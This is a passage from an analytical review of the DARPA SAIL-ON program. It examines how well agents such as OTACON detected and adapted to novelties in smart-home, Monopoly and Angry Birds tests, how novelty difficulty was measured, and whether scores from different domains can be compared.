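| 8. The day speeds up | 22.2% (15–32%) | 0% | 48.2 | 0.515 |

The differences between the best- and worst-detected types are far too large to be due to chance, but smaller ones, such as those between types 2, 3 and 5, could easily be. Zero false alarms in 90 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The mean delays for types 1 and 4 are rough because each comes from only 15 trials. The published table gives no spread for delay or PTI.

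These confidence intervals also account only for random variation between trials. Each type of novelty used data from only one or two of the four homes. The cold-weather tests, for example, all simulated the same home, so their ninety trials provide little evidence about how OTACON would do in a different house with a different resident.

To detect a change, OTACON built a statistical model of normal days and measured how unlikely each new set of readings was under that model, a quantity called surprisal. A lasting shift in surprisal, unlike a single unusual reading, suggested that the home had changed. OTACON also monitored the classifier that named the resident's activities, including its answers and accuracy. When the probability of a change passed a threshold, OTACON estimated when the change had happened and began retraining the classifier on data from after that point. The developers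 found that early versions performed poorly and adapted slowly when retrained on the new data alone, so they had the agent replace the old data gradually.

OTACON detected the shift in the resident's routine in 85 of 90 trials, but it detected the extra sensors and the disabled sensors in only 15 trials each. This is partly because OTACON adapted only when its performance had dropped, and the sensor changes were nuisance novelties that hardly affected accuracy.

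Whether those 150 missed or mistimed detections are failures depends on what the agent is for. If its only job is to name the resident's activities, not reporting the changes did little harm. But in the hardest version of type 4, all seven bedroom sensors stopped working. A caregiver would probably want to know that, even if the classifier could still infer from the time of day that the resident was asleep.

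After the changes that hurt performance, OTACON's lead over the baseline grew as it gathered new data. When another person's activity was mixed in, OTACON was about 8% more accurate than the baseline over the first 20 days and about 60% more accurate by the end. Its lead grew from 3% to 25% for fake departures, from zero to 17% for the cold-weather novelty, and from 36% to 55% for visitors. On types 1, 4 and 8, its lead barely changed.

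This is the clearest published evidence that a SAIL-ON agent adapted to changes its builders did not know about. Better tuning before the test would not explain why OTACON's lead grew so much over a trial. OTACON also tended to improve most on the changes it detected most often, since the five types with the largest improvement included all four that it detected in at least 87% of trials.

### Could simpler methods have done as well?

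Holder, Eaves and colleagues compared OTACON's detection with two standard drift detectors, the Drift Detection Method and the Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares each input's recent values with earlier ones. With their usual settings, both raised false alarms in almost every trial because the data from a normal home already varied a lot from day to day.

The researchers then tuned both methods. They made the Drift Detection Method wait for 10,000 examples and respond only to much larger increases in error, but it still raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every type of novelty. IncKS improved more, and did well on three of the eight types after the researchers required at least 60% of the inputs to show drift before it raised an alarm.

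IncKS beat OTACON on all three detection measures when cold made the motion sensors misfire. It correctly detected the change in 90.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% for OTACON, and had fewer false alarms (8.9% vs. 11.1%) and a shorter delay (29.7 days vs. 36.5). The difference in correct detections is too large to be chance. The misfires affected motion sensors all over the home, which probably suited IncKS because it reports a change only after most inputs have changed. Holder, Eaves and colleagues suggest that OTACON had more difficulty with a uniform increase across the sensors than with a change in behavior that affected only some of them.

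IncKS also nearly matched OTACON's CDT share when another person's activity was mixed in, but it raised more false alarms. With visitors, its CDT share was only slightly lower, but it took 16 days on average to detect them, while OTACON took less than one. On the other five types, IncKS raised false alarms in 63% to 88% of trials, so OTACON was the better general-purpose detector.

OTACON's developers worked blind, but the researchers tuned the drift detectors after seeing that their usual settings failed, apparently on the same trials. This gave the drift detectors an advantage, so OTACON's lead on most types is more impressive than it looks from the scores. It also makes the IncKS result on type 6 less certain, because nobody has shown that the same settings would work on new hidden changes. However, OTACON's developers helped with the tuning, and they had no particular reason to look for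 the best settings for a rival method.

IDEAL, which retrained every day without trying to detect changes, was a stronger competitor to OTACON. It did worse than OTACON only on type 3, somewhat better on types 4, 6 and 8, and about as well on the other four. Holder, Eaves and colleagues think IDEAL may have fitted too closely to one of the two people whose activities were mixed in type 3.

OTACON's three weaker results were on types of change that it often failed to detect, which left it without correct answers to learn from. IDEAL did better on type 4, which shows that retraining could help after the sensors in a room had stopped working. OTACON therefore lost a little by missing the change, even though accuracy had hardly fallen. In type 1, which added sensors, IDEAL could learn from the new readings every day and still did no better than OTACON, so ignoring them seems to have done almost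 no harm.

Holder and colleagues concluded from the whole program that performance does not depend directly on detection. This conclusion fits IDEAL better than OTACON.

Detection was useful in the smart home mainly because it reduced the need for labels. In a 200-day trial where the novelty arrived around day 40, an agent that reported it promptly would have used about 20% fewer labels than IDEAL. The saving would be much greater in a home where nothing changed for years. Apart from this saving, the smart-home results give little reason to prefer a novelty detector to daily retraining.

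### Results that are missing

There appears to be no public table comparing all ten agent teams across the three major evaluations. Holder and colleagues write that a complete review of the results was beyond the scope of their article and give general lessons instead of scores. The closest published substitute covers one evaluation in one domain. In 2021, the earlier Monopoly agent described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* detected more novelties than an unnamed "best competitor" in eight of nine groups and tied in the ninth.

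Readers therefore mostly see the results that agent teams chose to publish. Evaluators had a role in producing the scores, so a team probably couldn't invent a good result, but it could leave out a bad one or not write a paper at all. So the published detection rates are probably higher than the program's average, but nobody outside the program can say by how much without the missing scores.

Some accounts of external tests also give too little detail to compare their results. *Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning agent from Charles River Analytics that works out how the rules have changed and then searches for a new plan. The abstract reports that the agent's performance returned to its earlier level or better in a formal external evaluation and in the team's own demonstrations. Holder and colleagues say that the team demonstrated the agent in Monopoly and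 ViZDoom. The *Coltrane* abstract gives no scores, so it does not show how often the agent recovered or whether a baseline would have lost much performance on the same novelties.

Holder and colleagues report that researchers tested several AI agents and human players on changes to the physics of Angry Birds. The agents had improved, but the humans still handled the changes better. The Monopoly, PolyCraft and smart-home evaluations have no published human scores, so it is hard to know whether a person would also have missed a hard novelty that an agent missed.

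The vision domains have the least published evidence from blind tests. Prijatelj and colleagues tested existing video-recognition models on a public benchmark, which helps compare methods but does not show how a SAIL-ON team's agent handled hidden novelties. The vision model in PolyCraft faced hidden changes, but its input was scenes from a game. The final military evaluation, for which Chadwick and colleagues had planned to use several of the program's measures, also seems to have no public scores.

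## Can the difficulty of a novelty be known before agents meet it?

There is no full table of SAIL-ON scores, so readers have to judge each result by itself, which requires knowing how hard the test was. Detecting 80% of novelties is a much better result if most of them were subtle than if most were obvious. Readers can't determine the difficulty from the agent's score alone, because a low score may come from a hard test or a weak agent. DARPA therefore wanted generators that could insert changes of a chosen difficulty, and the novelty teams sorted their novelties into easy, medium and hard.

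*Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving systems, one that can handle oil on the road and one that can handle snow. To judge which system is better, we need to know which change is harder to handle. Developers could also use reliable difficulty labels in training, by starting an agent on easy novelties and moving to harder ones.

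### Several meanings of "hard"

In the smart home, a "hard" novelty was one that was hard to adapt to. Holder, Eaves and colleagues write that harder novelties were usually easier to detect because they caused a larger drop in accuracy. An agent could therefore get its best detection score and its worst reaction score on the same novelty.

Washington State set the three difficulty levels by increasing one quantity for each type of novelty. To change the resident's routine, it substituted sensor readings from 30 to 60 days later (easy), 120 to 150 days later (medium) or 260 to 300 days later (hard). To imitate the effect of cold on motion sensors, it gave the sensors a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of misfiring. The order within each type is believable, but there is no reason to think that a 15% chance of misfiring is as hard to cope with as three visitors, the hard level of another type.

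For some types of novelty, it is doubtful that the quantity measured difficulty at all. When new sensors came into use, the levels were 5, 10 and 30 extra sensors. An agent could ignore them and lose nothing, so the "hard" version mostly gave it more information to use if it could. The settings for speeding up the resident's day are unclear because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, the day runs 2, 5 or 10 times as fast. In the text, it shrinks to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 of its length, which makes it about 1.1, 2 or 10 times as fast. Doubling the speed is therefore the easy level in the table but the medium level in the text.

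A novelty that lowers an agent's accuracy more at first can also take less time to adapt to. When the resident faked departures, OTACON's accuracy fell further at the harder levels, as the designers expected, but to their surprise it recovered in fewer days. They suggest that the extra fake departures gave the agent more examples to learn from. At 18 a day, it would see as many in ten days as it would in a month at six a day.

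In Monopoly, the labels covered both detection and use. Thai and colleagues give the example of a new action, which was easy if the agent could take it at any time, medium if the agent could discover it by watching other players, and hard if it was possible only in particular circumstances, so that the agent might have to explore to find it. These definitions are mostly based on how an agent comes across a novelty, and less on how much the novelty matters or how hard it is to work out a good response.

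Adding a third die to Monopoly is a novelty that is easy to detect but harder to use. Any agent that reads the dice will notice it on the first roll. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that it also lowers the value of owning a color group. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, by throwing a double one. With three dice the lowest possible throw is three, so the chance is zero. Railroads, which are spread around the board, become relatively more attractive. To take advantage of these changes, an agent needs some understanding of probability and the board's layout.

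### Did the Monopoly labels match the scores?

The 2021 Monopoly evaluation is the best public check on the labels. Its class novelties added new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties changed values such as rents, and representation novelties moved properties or changed their color groups. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports scores for the agent from Arizona State and Tufts and for its best competitor.

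| Novelties | Detected by the agent | Detected by the competitor | Agent's win rate | Competitor's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40.0% | 20.0% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20.0% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80.0% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
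| Attribute, hard | 75.0% | 20.0% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52.0% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32.0% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

If the difficulty labels were right, the agent's win rate should fall from easy to hard novelties. It falls for class novelties, from 71% to 65% to 29%, but rises for representation novelties, from 75% to 78% to 82%. For attribute novelties it rises from 70% to 94% and then drops to 62%, and the agent won far more games after medium attribute changes than under the normal rules.

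The difficulty labels partly matched the results. Among the class and attribute changes, both agents won least often on the hard novelties. But among the representation changes, both won most often on the hard ones, and in four of the six comparisons between easy and medium, the agent won more often on the medium novelties. The competitor column needs some caution because the best competitor may be a different team in different rows. Its win rates for easy class and easy representation novelties are also the same to three decimal places, so one may be a copying error.

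Detection rates did not consistently follow the difficulty labels either. The agent from Arizona State and Tufts detected somewhat more of the hard class novelties than the easy ones, but fewer of the hard attribute and representation novelties. The competitor's detection rate for representation novelties rose with each difficulty level.

The most likely reason is that each group contained very few novelties. The percentages fit groups of about 25 to 30 trials (90.32% is 28 out of 31, for example, and 3.33% is 1 out of 30). If each group had five or six novelties, each novelty had about five trials, and misjudging the difficulty of one could reverse the order of two groups. Dice luck is less likely to explain the larger differences. If half of each 100-game trial came after the novelty, 25 trials would provide 1,250 games, and chance would rarely shift a win rate by more than about 3 percentage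 points.

Competition in Monopoly may also have misled the evaluators. The three scripted opponents could not adapt, so a drastic rearrangement of the board might hurt their play more than the agent's. The agent would then win more often even though the change made the game harder for everybody. A label that describes only the size of the change can't account for this effect.

The later evaluation that Thai and colleagues describe used different types of novelty, but its win rates matched the difficulty labels no better. The win rate did not fall steadily from easy to hard for any of the three types, and for two of them the agent won more often after hard novelties than after medium ones. The labels matched detection better, since the only novelties the agent missed were in a hard group. However, Peng and colleagues had already noticed that their agent's win rate did not always drop when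 it missed a novelty, so a label that correctly predicts detection may still not predict performance.

### Measuring the damage to a baseline agent

The screening method in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* also grades novelties by how much they change a baseline agent's win rate, rather than by judgment. In Monopoly, a change of 0.66% to 4% in the baseline's wins counted as low, 4% to 9% as medium, and more than 9% as high. The 0.66% minimum was how much the baseline's results normally varied between runs.

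A novelty's effect was often hard to guess from its description. Paying every player $1,000 for passing Go, instead of the usual $200, cut the baseline's wins by about 20%. Fining every player $500 for passing Go raised them by about 5%. Cancelling all rent unless the owner was in jail cut the baseline's wins by 99.9%.

However, the scale did little to separate the novelties, since 11 of the 12 in Monopoly and all six in ViZDoom were graded high. The grades also measure how much a novelty harms an agent that does not adapt, rather than how hard it is to adapt. An agent might recover from a disastrous change with one simple adjustment but have no way to recover from a mild one.

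### How far do the working solutions move?

Nikonova and colleagues, from the Australian team that built SAIL-ON's Angry Birds tests, tried to predict how hard it would be to adapt to a novelty, without using the agents under test. They looked at solutions, meaning sequences of actions that complete the task, such as a series of shots that destroys all the pigs in an Angry Birds level. A novelty should be harder to handle if it leaves fewer solutions, or if the remaining solutions are far from the old ones.

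They first define the distance between two solutions with the same number of actions, *n*:

- *d* = sum of the distances between matching actions ÷ (*n* × largest possible distance between two actions)

This is 0 if the solutions are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible. They then group the solutions by length, pair old solutions with their closest new ones, and calculate a score for each length:

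- *D*ₙ = [(number of old solutions − number of new solutions) + sum of *d* over the pairs] ÷ larger of the two numbers of solutions

The difficulty of the novelty, *D*, is the sum of these scores divided by the number of different lengths. (The published formula uses one symbol both for this number and for the number of solutions, but dividing by the number of solutions a second time would usually give much smaller values than the published ones.)

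Suppose a level needs only one shot and ten different shots work before the novelty. If four shots work afterwards, each at a distance of 0.2 from the closest old one, *D* is (6 + 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.68. If ten shots still work but each has moved by 0.2, *D* is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. If 14 work, *D* is (−4 + 2) ÷ 14 = −0.14. Nikonova and colleagues call a novelty easy if *D* is 0 or less, medium if it is above 0 and up to 0.3, and hard if it is above 0.3. The three examples are therefore hard, medium and easy.

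Finding every solution would take too long, so the researchers sampled solutions by running 50 agents that acted at random for 100 episodes, with and without the novelty. They did this for 12 novelties, using 100 levels for each. They then ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty and measured the change in the share of levels passed.

| Novelty | Distance (*D*) | Predicted difficulty | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
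|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | Hard | −35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | Hard | −13 |
| 10 | 0.43 | Hard | −10 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Medium | −9 |
| 9 | 0.28 | Medium | −17 |
| 5 | 0.26 | Medium | −7 |
| 11 | 0.23 | Medium | −2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | Medium | −19 |
| 12 | −0.03 | Easy | −7 |
| 8 | −0.10 | Easy | −13 |
| 3 | −0.15 | Easy | +20 |
| 4 | −0.16 | Easy | −5 |

The agents lost an average of 19 points on the hard novelties, 11 on the medium ones and 1 on the easy ones, so the groups are in the right order. The rank correlation between distance and loss is about 0.57, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. With only 12 novelties, this is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.86.

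Much of the correlation comes from novelty 1, which did by far the most harm, and novelty 3, which helped the agents. Without these two, the correlation falls to about 0.28. The average pass rate after the novelty was 39% for both easy and medium novelties and 22% for hard ones, so the method separated hard novelties from the rest but barely distinguished easy from medium.

Nikonova and colleagues conclude that the method predicts difficulty with high accuracy. They acknowledge two errors, novelties 8 and 11, whose labels they think should be swapped. They suspect they sampled too few levels or random agents. But novelties 7 and 9, which they labeled medium, reduced the agents' performance more than two of the three hard ones did. The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but 12 novelties are too few to support a claim of high accuracy.

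The formula also has a weakness that more sampling would not fix. An increase in the number of solutions can cancel out the effect of moving them. Suppose 10 shots work before the novelty and 20 work afterwards, all as far as possible from the old ones. Then *D* is (−10 + 10) ÷ 20 = 0, and the novelty counts as easy. The level has become easier for an agent that shoots at random, but an agent that sticks to the shots it has learned will fail every time because none of them work any more.

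### Which shots would reveal a changed object?

The same Australian group had already studied how hard novelties are to detect. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) covers objects that look normal but behave differently, such as an unusually bouncy wooden block. If no bird can reach or disturb the block, even a perfect agent can't detect the novelty, so evaluators can't learn anything about the agent's ability from a miss.

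The method calculates the difficulty of each game level separately. It assumes that the player knows exactly how normal objects move and will notice any visible difference, so the result is a lower limit for real players. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the objects that a bird can hit directly. Gravity allows at most two paths to any point, a low one and a high one, and at least one must be free of obstacles.
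2. Work out which other objects each hit would move. Blocks fall if they lose their support, and a block that survives the hit may slide or tip into its neighbor.
3. Check whether the changed object would move in a way that reveals the change. Altered friction shows when a block slides, for example, but not when it falls through the air.
4. Calculate two difficulty scores from these results and average them.

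The first score starts with the share of possible targets that would reveal nothing. If any target would reveal the novelty, the calculation stops there. Otherwise, it assumes that the player shoots at the most informative target, the one that disturbs the most objects that might be novel, and repeats the count for the new layout. It then divides the total by the number of birds. The second score assumes that the player always chooses the most informative target. It is the number of shots that reveal nothing before one succeeds, divided by the number of birds.

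Suppose a player has three birds and no target would reveal the novelty at first. After one shot, two of the eight remaining targets would reveal it, including the most informative one. The first score is (1 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.58. The second is 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 because one shot was wasted. Their average is 0.46, on a scale where 0 means the player can't miss the novelty and 1 means the player can't find it.

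No suitable AI agents were publicly available for Angry Birds, so the researchers tested the method on 20 human volunteers. The players first practiced on ten normal levels as often as they liked, then played 15 test levels once each. Each test level had one of three novelties: the pigs fell more slowly, the wood was four times as bouncy, or the stone was five times as hard to destroy. The researchers had generated 100 levels for each novelty, ranked them by calculated difficulty, divided them into thirds, and picked the test levels at random from those thirds.

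For all three novelties, players detected the change most often in the easy levels and least often in the hard ones. With the slow-falling pigs, everyone detected it in the easy levels and nobody did in the hard ones. The number of shots players needed also mostly matched the predictions, except that the tougher stone took fewer shots to detect in medium levels than in easy ones. The researchers observed that some players kept shooting to make sure after they had noticed the change.

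This is better evidence than any for the Monopoly labels, because the researchers calculated the difficulty before checking it. But the test used only fifteen game levels across three novelties and three difficulty labels, an average of fewer than two per combination, so one unusual level could have a large effect. "Hard" also means only the hardest third for that novelty, so the experiment can't show whether bouncy wood is harder to detect than tough stone.

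The method does not account for the size of a change, so a block twice as heavy as normal gets the same score as one three times as heavy. It also can't predict what a falling object will hit. Using it in another domain would require new rules for how objects move, and it is hard to see what would replace such rules in Monopoly.

The novelty that made pigs fall slowly went from obvious to undetectable when only the arrangement of the level changed. Any difficulty label attached to the novelty alone would therefore have been wrong for many of the levels in which it appeared.

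### Crossing every novelty with every situation

*NovPhy*, the Australian team's later test bed, is designed to separate the two sources of difficulty. It combines eight novelties, one of each SAIL-ON type, with five physical situations in Angry Birds. The player has to destroy the pigs with a single force, with several forces, or by making objects roll, fall or slide. The team generated 350 levels for each of the 40 combinations.

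Evaluators can then average an agent's scores for one novelty over all five situations to see how well it copes with that novelty in general. They can also average its scores for one situation over all eight novelties to see how well it handles, say, rolling objects when something has changed. If a test used magnetic wood only in rolling levels and reversed gravity only in sliding levels, evaluators couldn't tell whether a low score came from the novelty or the situation.

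The designers also made the novelty unavoidable and ensured that the normal and changed levels required different solutions. This rules out nuisance novelties, but they acknowledge that it makes detection almost trivial, because an agent only needs to notice that its usual solution has stopped working. The scores are therefore more useful for studying adaptation than detection.

The team tested 47 people and 11 agents. The table compares the people with DQN Adapt, an agent that learned by trial and error and had an added component for adjusting to novelty. It shows the share of levels passed late in the trial, meaning the last two of four changed levels for people and the last 20 of 40 for the agent. The software signaled to the agent when the novelty arrived, so the agent's score does not depend on its ability to detect novelty.

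| Novelty | People | DQN Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new color | 95% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 56% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% |
| Gravity is reversed | 92% | 1% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 45% |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 21% |

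The moved slingshot was the easiest novelty for people and the hardest for the agent. None of the 11 agents passed any levels with it. People had the most trouble with the magnetic wood, where DQN Adapt did slightly better than people, but the agent had ten times as many levels to learn from. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.27. With eight novelties, that is too weak to show that the orders are opposed, but it is no evidence that they agree.

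Pass rates also varied by situation. DQN Adapt passed 59% of rolling levels, 57% of falling levels and 55% of sliding levels, but only 37% of levels that needed a single force and 11% of those that needed several. People passed between 79% and 88% of levels in all five situations.

Averages can still hide a problem that arises in only one combination, so evaluators need to look at all 40 results. People detected almost every novelty, but they were worst at detecting the stronger air current in a single-force level. The current was invisible until a bird flew through it, and players had to adjust their aim only slightly, so some people adapted without noticing that anything had changed.

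People also scored lower on combinations that required very precise shots. A player may understand that wood has become magnetic and still miss the target. So a novelty can be hard to notice, hard to work out, or hard to respond to even when the player knows what to do, and a pass rate does not distinguish between the last two.

### Does difficulty belong to the novelty or to the pair?

Pinto et al. and Nikonova et al. both wanted a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the agent. Evaluators could then give two agents equally hard tests, or check whether a new set of novelties is harder than the last. If difficulty is measured on a different scale for each agent, a score of 60% on hard novelties can't be compared between agents.

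Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, takes the opposite view. Alspector worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, with funding from SAIL-ON, and held that novelty is "in the eye of the beholder." Difficulty, on this account, is the amount of editing that an agent's own model of the world needs before the agent can perform acceptably again. The definition comes from information theory:

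- Difficulty = length of the shortest program that turns the agent's old solution into an adequate new one ÷ length of the shortest program that produces the new solution from nothing

The result is close to 0 if the old solution needs little change and close to 1 if the old solution doesn't help. Suppose one Monopoly agent stores a probability for each face of each die, while another has fair dice built into its code. If a loaded die replaces a fair one, the first agent has to change a few numbers and the second needs a new component. By Alspector's measure, the loaded die is an easier novelty for the first agent.

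No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so Alspector proposes approximating it by compressing the agent's model before and after it adapts. One version subtracts the old compressed length from the new one and divides the result by the new length. This version would miss some changes. If the fine for leaving jail drops from $50 to $23, the agent replaces one number with another of the same length, and the difference could be zero. Alspector presents the measure as a proposal that still needs testing.

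It would also have been awkward to use in SAIL-ON. Evaluators would have had to examine each agent's internal model, which a double-blind test does not allow. They would also have needed a version of the agent that had already adapted well, so they could not have calculated the difficulty until somebody had solved the problem. The Australian methods require neither access to an agent's internal model nor an agent that has already adapted.

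Even so, the published scores are considerable evidence that difficulty depends on the agent. In the 2021 Monopoly evaluation, the agent from Arizona State and Tufts won more often than its competitor in every group except the hard class novelties, where it won 29% of games and the competitor won 43%. It had also detected twice as many of those novelties as the competitor. Something about them hurt the stronger agent more, so the label "hard" did not describe the same level of difficulty for both agents.

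The slingshot novelty in *NovPhy* is an even clearer case, because the cause of the difficulty is known. DQN Adapt chose its own targets but relied on a planner supplied with the test bed to work out how to hit them. The planner's calculations depended on the usual slingshot position and direction of gravity, and the agent could not correct them. This made the novelty impossible for DQN Adapt, although people handled it easily by aiming the other way.

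But similar agents can have difficulty with the same novelties. *NovPhy* tested a second learning agent with the same added component and planner as DQN Adapt, and the eight novelties had almost exactly the same order of difficulty for both. A difficulty label may therefore hold only for agents of similar design. That would be a problem for a program like SAIL-ON, which deliberately funded teams with different approaches, and a bigger one when the agents also work in different domains.

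The test by Nikonova and colleagues can't show whether a novelty's difficulty can be known before agents meet it, because they published the change in pass rate only as an average over the agents. An average of −13 points could mean that every agent lost 13, in which case the novelty has a difficulty of its own. It could also mean that half of them lost 26 and the others lost nothing, in which case the difficulty depends on the agent.

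## Can scores from different domains be compared?

DARPA wanted methods that would work in any domain, so it needed to compare results from domains such as Monopoly and a smart home. An agent with an NRP of 0.9 in Monopoly hasn't necessarily done as well as one with 0.9 in a smart home, even though NRP and PTI turn win rates and accuracies into ratios without units, which seem easy to compare.

### What an NRP of 0.9 means

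The domains differ in what an episode is and how an agent earns its score. The table includes CartPole3D, Washington State's three-dimensional version of CartPole, described in Pereyda and Holder's *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* (2025). The lengths for Monopoly and PolyCraft are estimates from *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*.

| Domain | One episode | Performance | Does the agent act? |
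|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | A game of about 120 turns | Share of games won | Yes |
| Smart home | A day with a few hundred to over a thousand answers | Share of answers that are right | No, it only classifies |
| PolyCraft | An attempt to build a pogo stick, about 500 actions | Reward for finishing, minus a cost for each action | Yes |
| CartPole3D | Up to 200 time steps | Share of the 200 steps for which the pole stays up | Yes |

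A detection delay of five episodes is about 600 turns in Monopoly, 150 of them the agent's. In CartPole3D it is at most 1,000 time steps, and in a smart home it is well over 1,000 answers.

The bottom of the NRP scale also differs between domains. In Monopoly, where the baseline wins 65% of games, an NRP of 0.9 means winning 58.5%, and an average player, who wins 25%, has an NRP of 0.38. In the smart home, picking one of the 11 activities at random would be right about 9% of the time. If the baseline's accuracy were 80%, random guessing would have an NRP of 0.11.

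Luck affects Monopoly scores much more than smart-home scores, because a smart-home trial has tens of thousands of answers after the novelty. If a Monopoly agent plays 50 games after the novelty and its true win rate is 58.5%, its NRP for that tournament could easily fall anywhere between 0.7 and 1.1.

In PolyCraft, an agent can finish every task and still have an NRP well below 1. Finishing earns 256,000 points and chopping down a tree deducts 5,000, so an agent that has to chop ten extra trees loses about a fifth of the reward. The most harm a change can do also varies by domain. Cancelling most rent eliminated almost all of the Monopoly baseline's wins, while extra sensors in the smart home did almost no harm.

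The baselines differ in what they can observe as well as in how strong they are. In CartPole3D, balls bounce around the cart, and most of the 16 novelties change how the balls behave. Pereyda and Holder did not give their baseline data on the balls because leaving it out made training more stable. An agent that can observe the balls may therefore beat the baseline without any special method for handling novelty.

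The widest gap is between domains where the agent acts and domains where it classifies. A wrong answer in the smart home does not change what the resident does next, but a wrong move in Monopoly can leave the agent bankrupt. *Open Issues in Open World Learning*, by the University of Notre Dame computer scientist Scheirer, lists the differences between the two kinds of domain among the problems still open after SAIL-ON. Scheirer concludes that researchers can reduce an agent's dependence on its domain but not yet remove it.

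### Labels that do not match

The names of the measures are also inconsistent. The program's software uses M1 for the detection delay, while Thai and colleagues use it for the share of correctly detected trials, so an M1 of 90 would be very poor under the first definition and very good under the second.

One measure can also have several names. Pereyda and Holder use the name "asymptotic PTI." Chadwick and colleagues planned to report the same measure in the military domain as "asymptotic novelty reaction performance," which is Pinto and colleagues' name for it. Chadwick and colleagues also call the detection delay "instances to detect novelty."

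The meaning of "hard" has also changed. In 2022, Doctor and colleagues wrote that the program's difficulty levels referred to both detecting a novelty and adapting to it. In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, which has several of the same authors, the levels refer only to adapting.

### A common scale of complexity

Doctor and colleagues proposed to make domains comparable by measuring how complex each one is. They distinguished complexity, which describes everything that could happen in a domain, from difficulty, which is the challenge of one particular novelty within it. They hoped that knowing a domain's complexity would help predict the difficulty of its novelties.

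One of their examples is an underwater robot developed in a simulator, where the sensor readings changed only when the situation did. In the sea, noise produced many different readings for the same situation. The robot's planner made a new plan whenever the readings differed, which could leave the robot stuck or drifting. Its developers solved the problem by simplifying the sensor data before the planner received them.

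The proposal divides complexity into two parts. Intrinsic complexity is the same for every agent, and includes the environment's objects and rules and the possible ways to complete the task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent's goals, plans and skills. For example, a rock can stop a robot vacuum cleaner but not a robot bulldozer.

A complex environment does not always make a task complex. A self-driving car operates among thousands of kinds of objects, but driving it forward one meter is easier than winning at chess. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex but can make the maze easier to solve if the boulder blocks a wrong path.

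The researchers estimate both parts of complexity with three kinds of measure:

- Dimensionality is the size of the problem. The intrinsic version counts possible states, and the extrinsic version considers how long a series of decisions the agent needs to succeed.
- Sparsity is how thinly the useful information is spread or, for an agent, how few of the possible attempts succeed.
- Diversity is how hard the domain is to summarize or, for an agent, how hard it is to tell good choices from bad ones.

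### CartPole in two and three dimensions

The clearest worked comparison in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* is between ordinary CartPole and CartPole3D. To count the states, the researchers divide each continuous quantity into steps. Ordinary CartPole has 100 cart positions, 10 cart speeds, 100 pole angles and 10 speeds of rotation:

- 100 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 10⁶ states, so the state-space complexity is log₁₀(10⁶) = 6

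In CartPole3D, the cart moves in two directions and the pole has three angles. With one ball, which moves in three directions, the count is:

- Cart: 100² × 10² = 10⁶
- Pole: 100³ × 10³ = 10⁹
- Ball: 100³ × 10³ = 10⁹
- Total: 10²⁴ states, so the state-space complexity is 24

Another measure, game-tree complexity, is the number of possible sequences of actions. The table also includes a version of ordinary CartPole with gravity raised from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared.

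| Measure | CartPole | High-gravity CartPole | CartPole3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space complexity | 6 | Not given | 24 |
| Game-tree complexity | 30 | Not given | 60 |
| Share of action sequences that succeed | 11.7% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Inequality among trained agents' scores (Gini index) | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Entropy of the observations | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

Most of these results fit the intuition that the three-dimensional task is more complex, but other reasonable choices would change the numbers. CartPole3D can have up to four balls, and with four its state-space complexity would be 51. The game-tree figures are based on games of 100 time steps, although the sparsity calculation uses 200. With 200 steps, ordinary CartPole would also have a game-tree complexity of 60.

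The two sparsity measures give conflicting results for CartPole3D. Its smaller share of successful sequences means that success is rarer there. But a higher Gini index is supposed to mean greater sparsity, and CartPole3D has the lowest index of any domain. The researchers calculated the index from the scores of about 1,400 trained agents per domain. The index is low whenever the agents score about equally, whether they all do well or all do badly.

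### Does complexity predict agents' scores?

High-gravity CartPole is a small test of this, although the researchers do not present it as one. They report that the increase in gravity roughly halved a standard learning agent's average performance. Yet the share of successful sequences barely changed, and the entropy fell, which would normally suggest a simpler task. The dimensionality would stay the same, because higher gravity adds no states or actions. An evaluator who relied on these measures would not have expected agents to do so much worse.

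Another problem is that different kinds of dimensionality can rank the same domains differently by complexity. Monopoly has more states than PolyCraft's pogo-stick task, about 10⁸⁰ against 10⁶⁰, but far fewer possible sequences of actions. The researchers assume 12 possible branches at each turn of Monopoly and 43 possible actions at each step in PolyCraft. Over a typical game, that gives about 10¹³⁰ sequences in Monopoly and 10⁸¹⁷ in PolyCraft.

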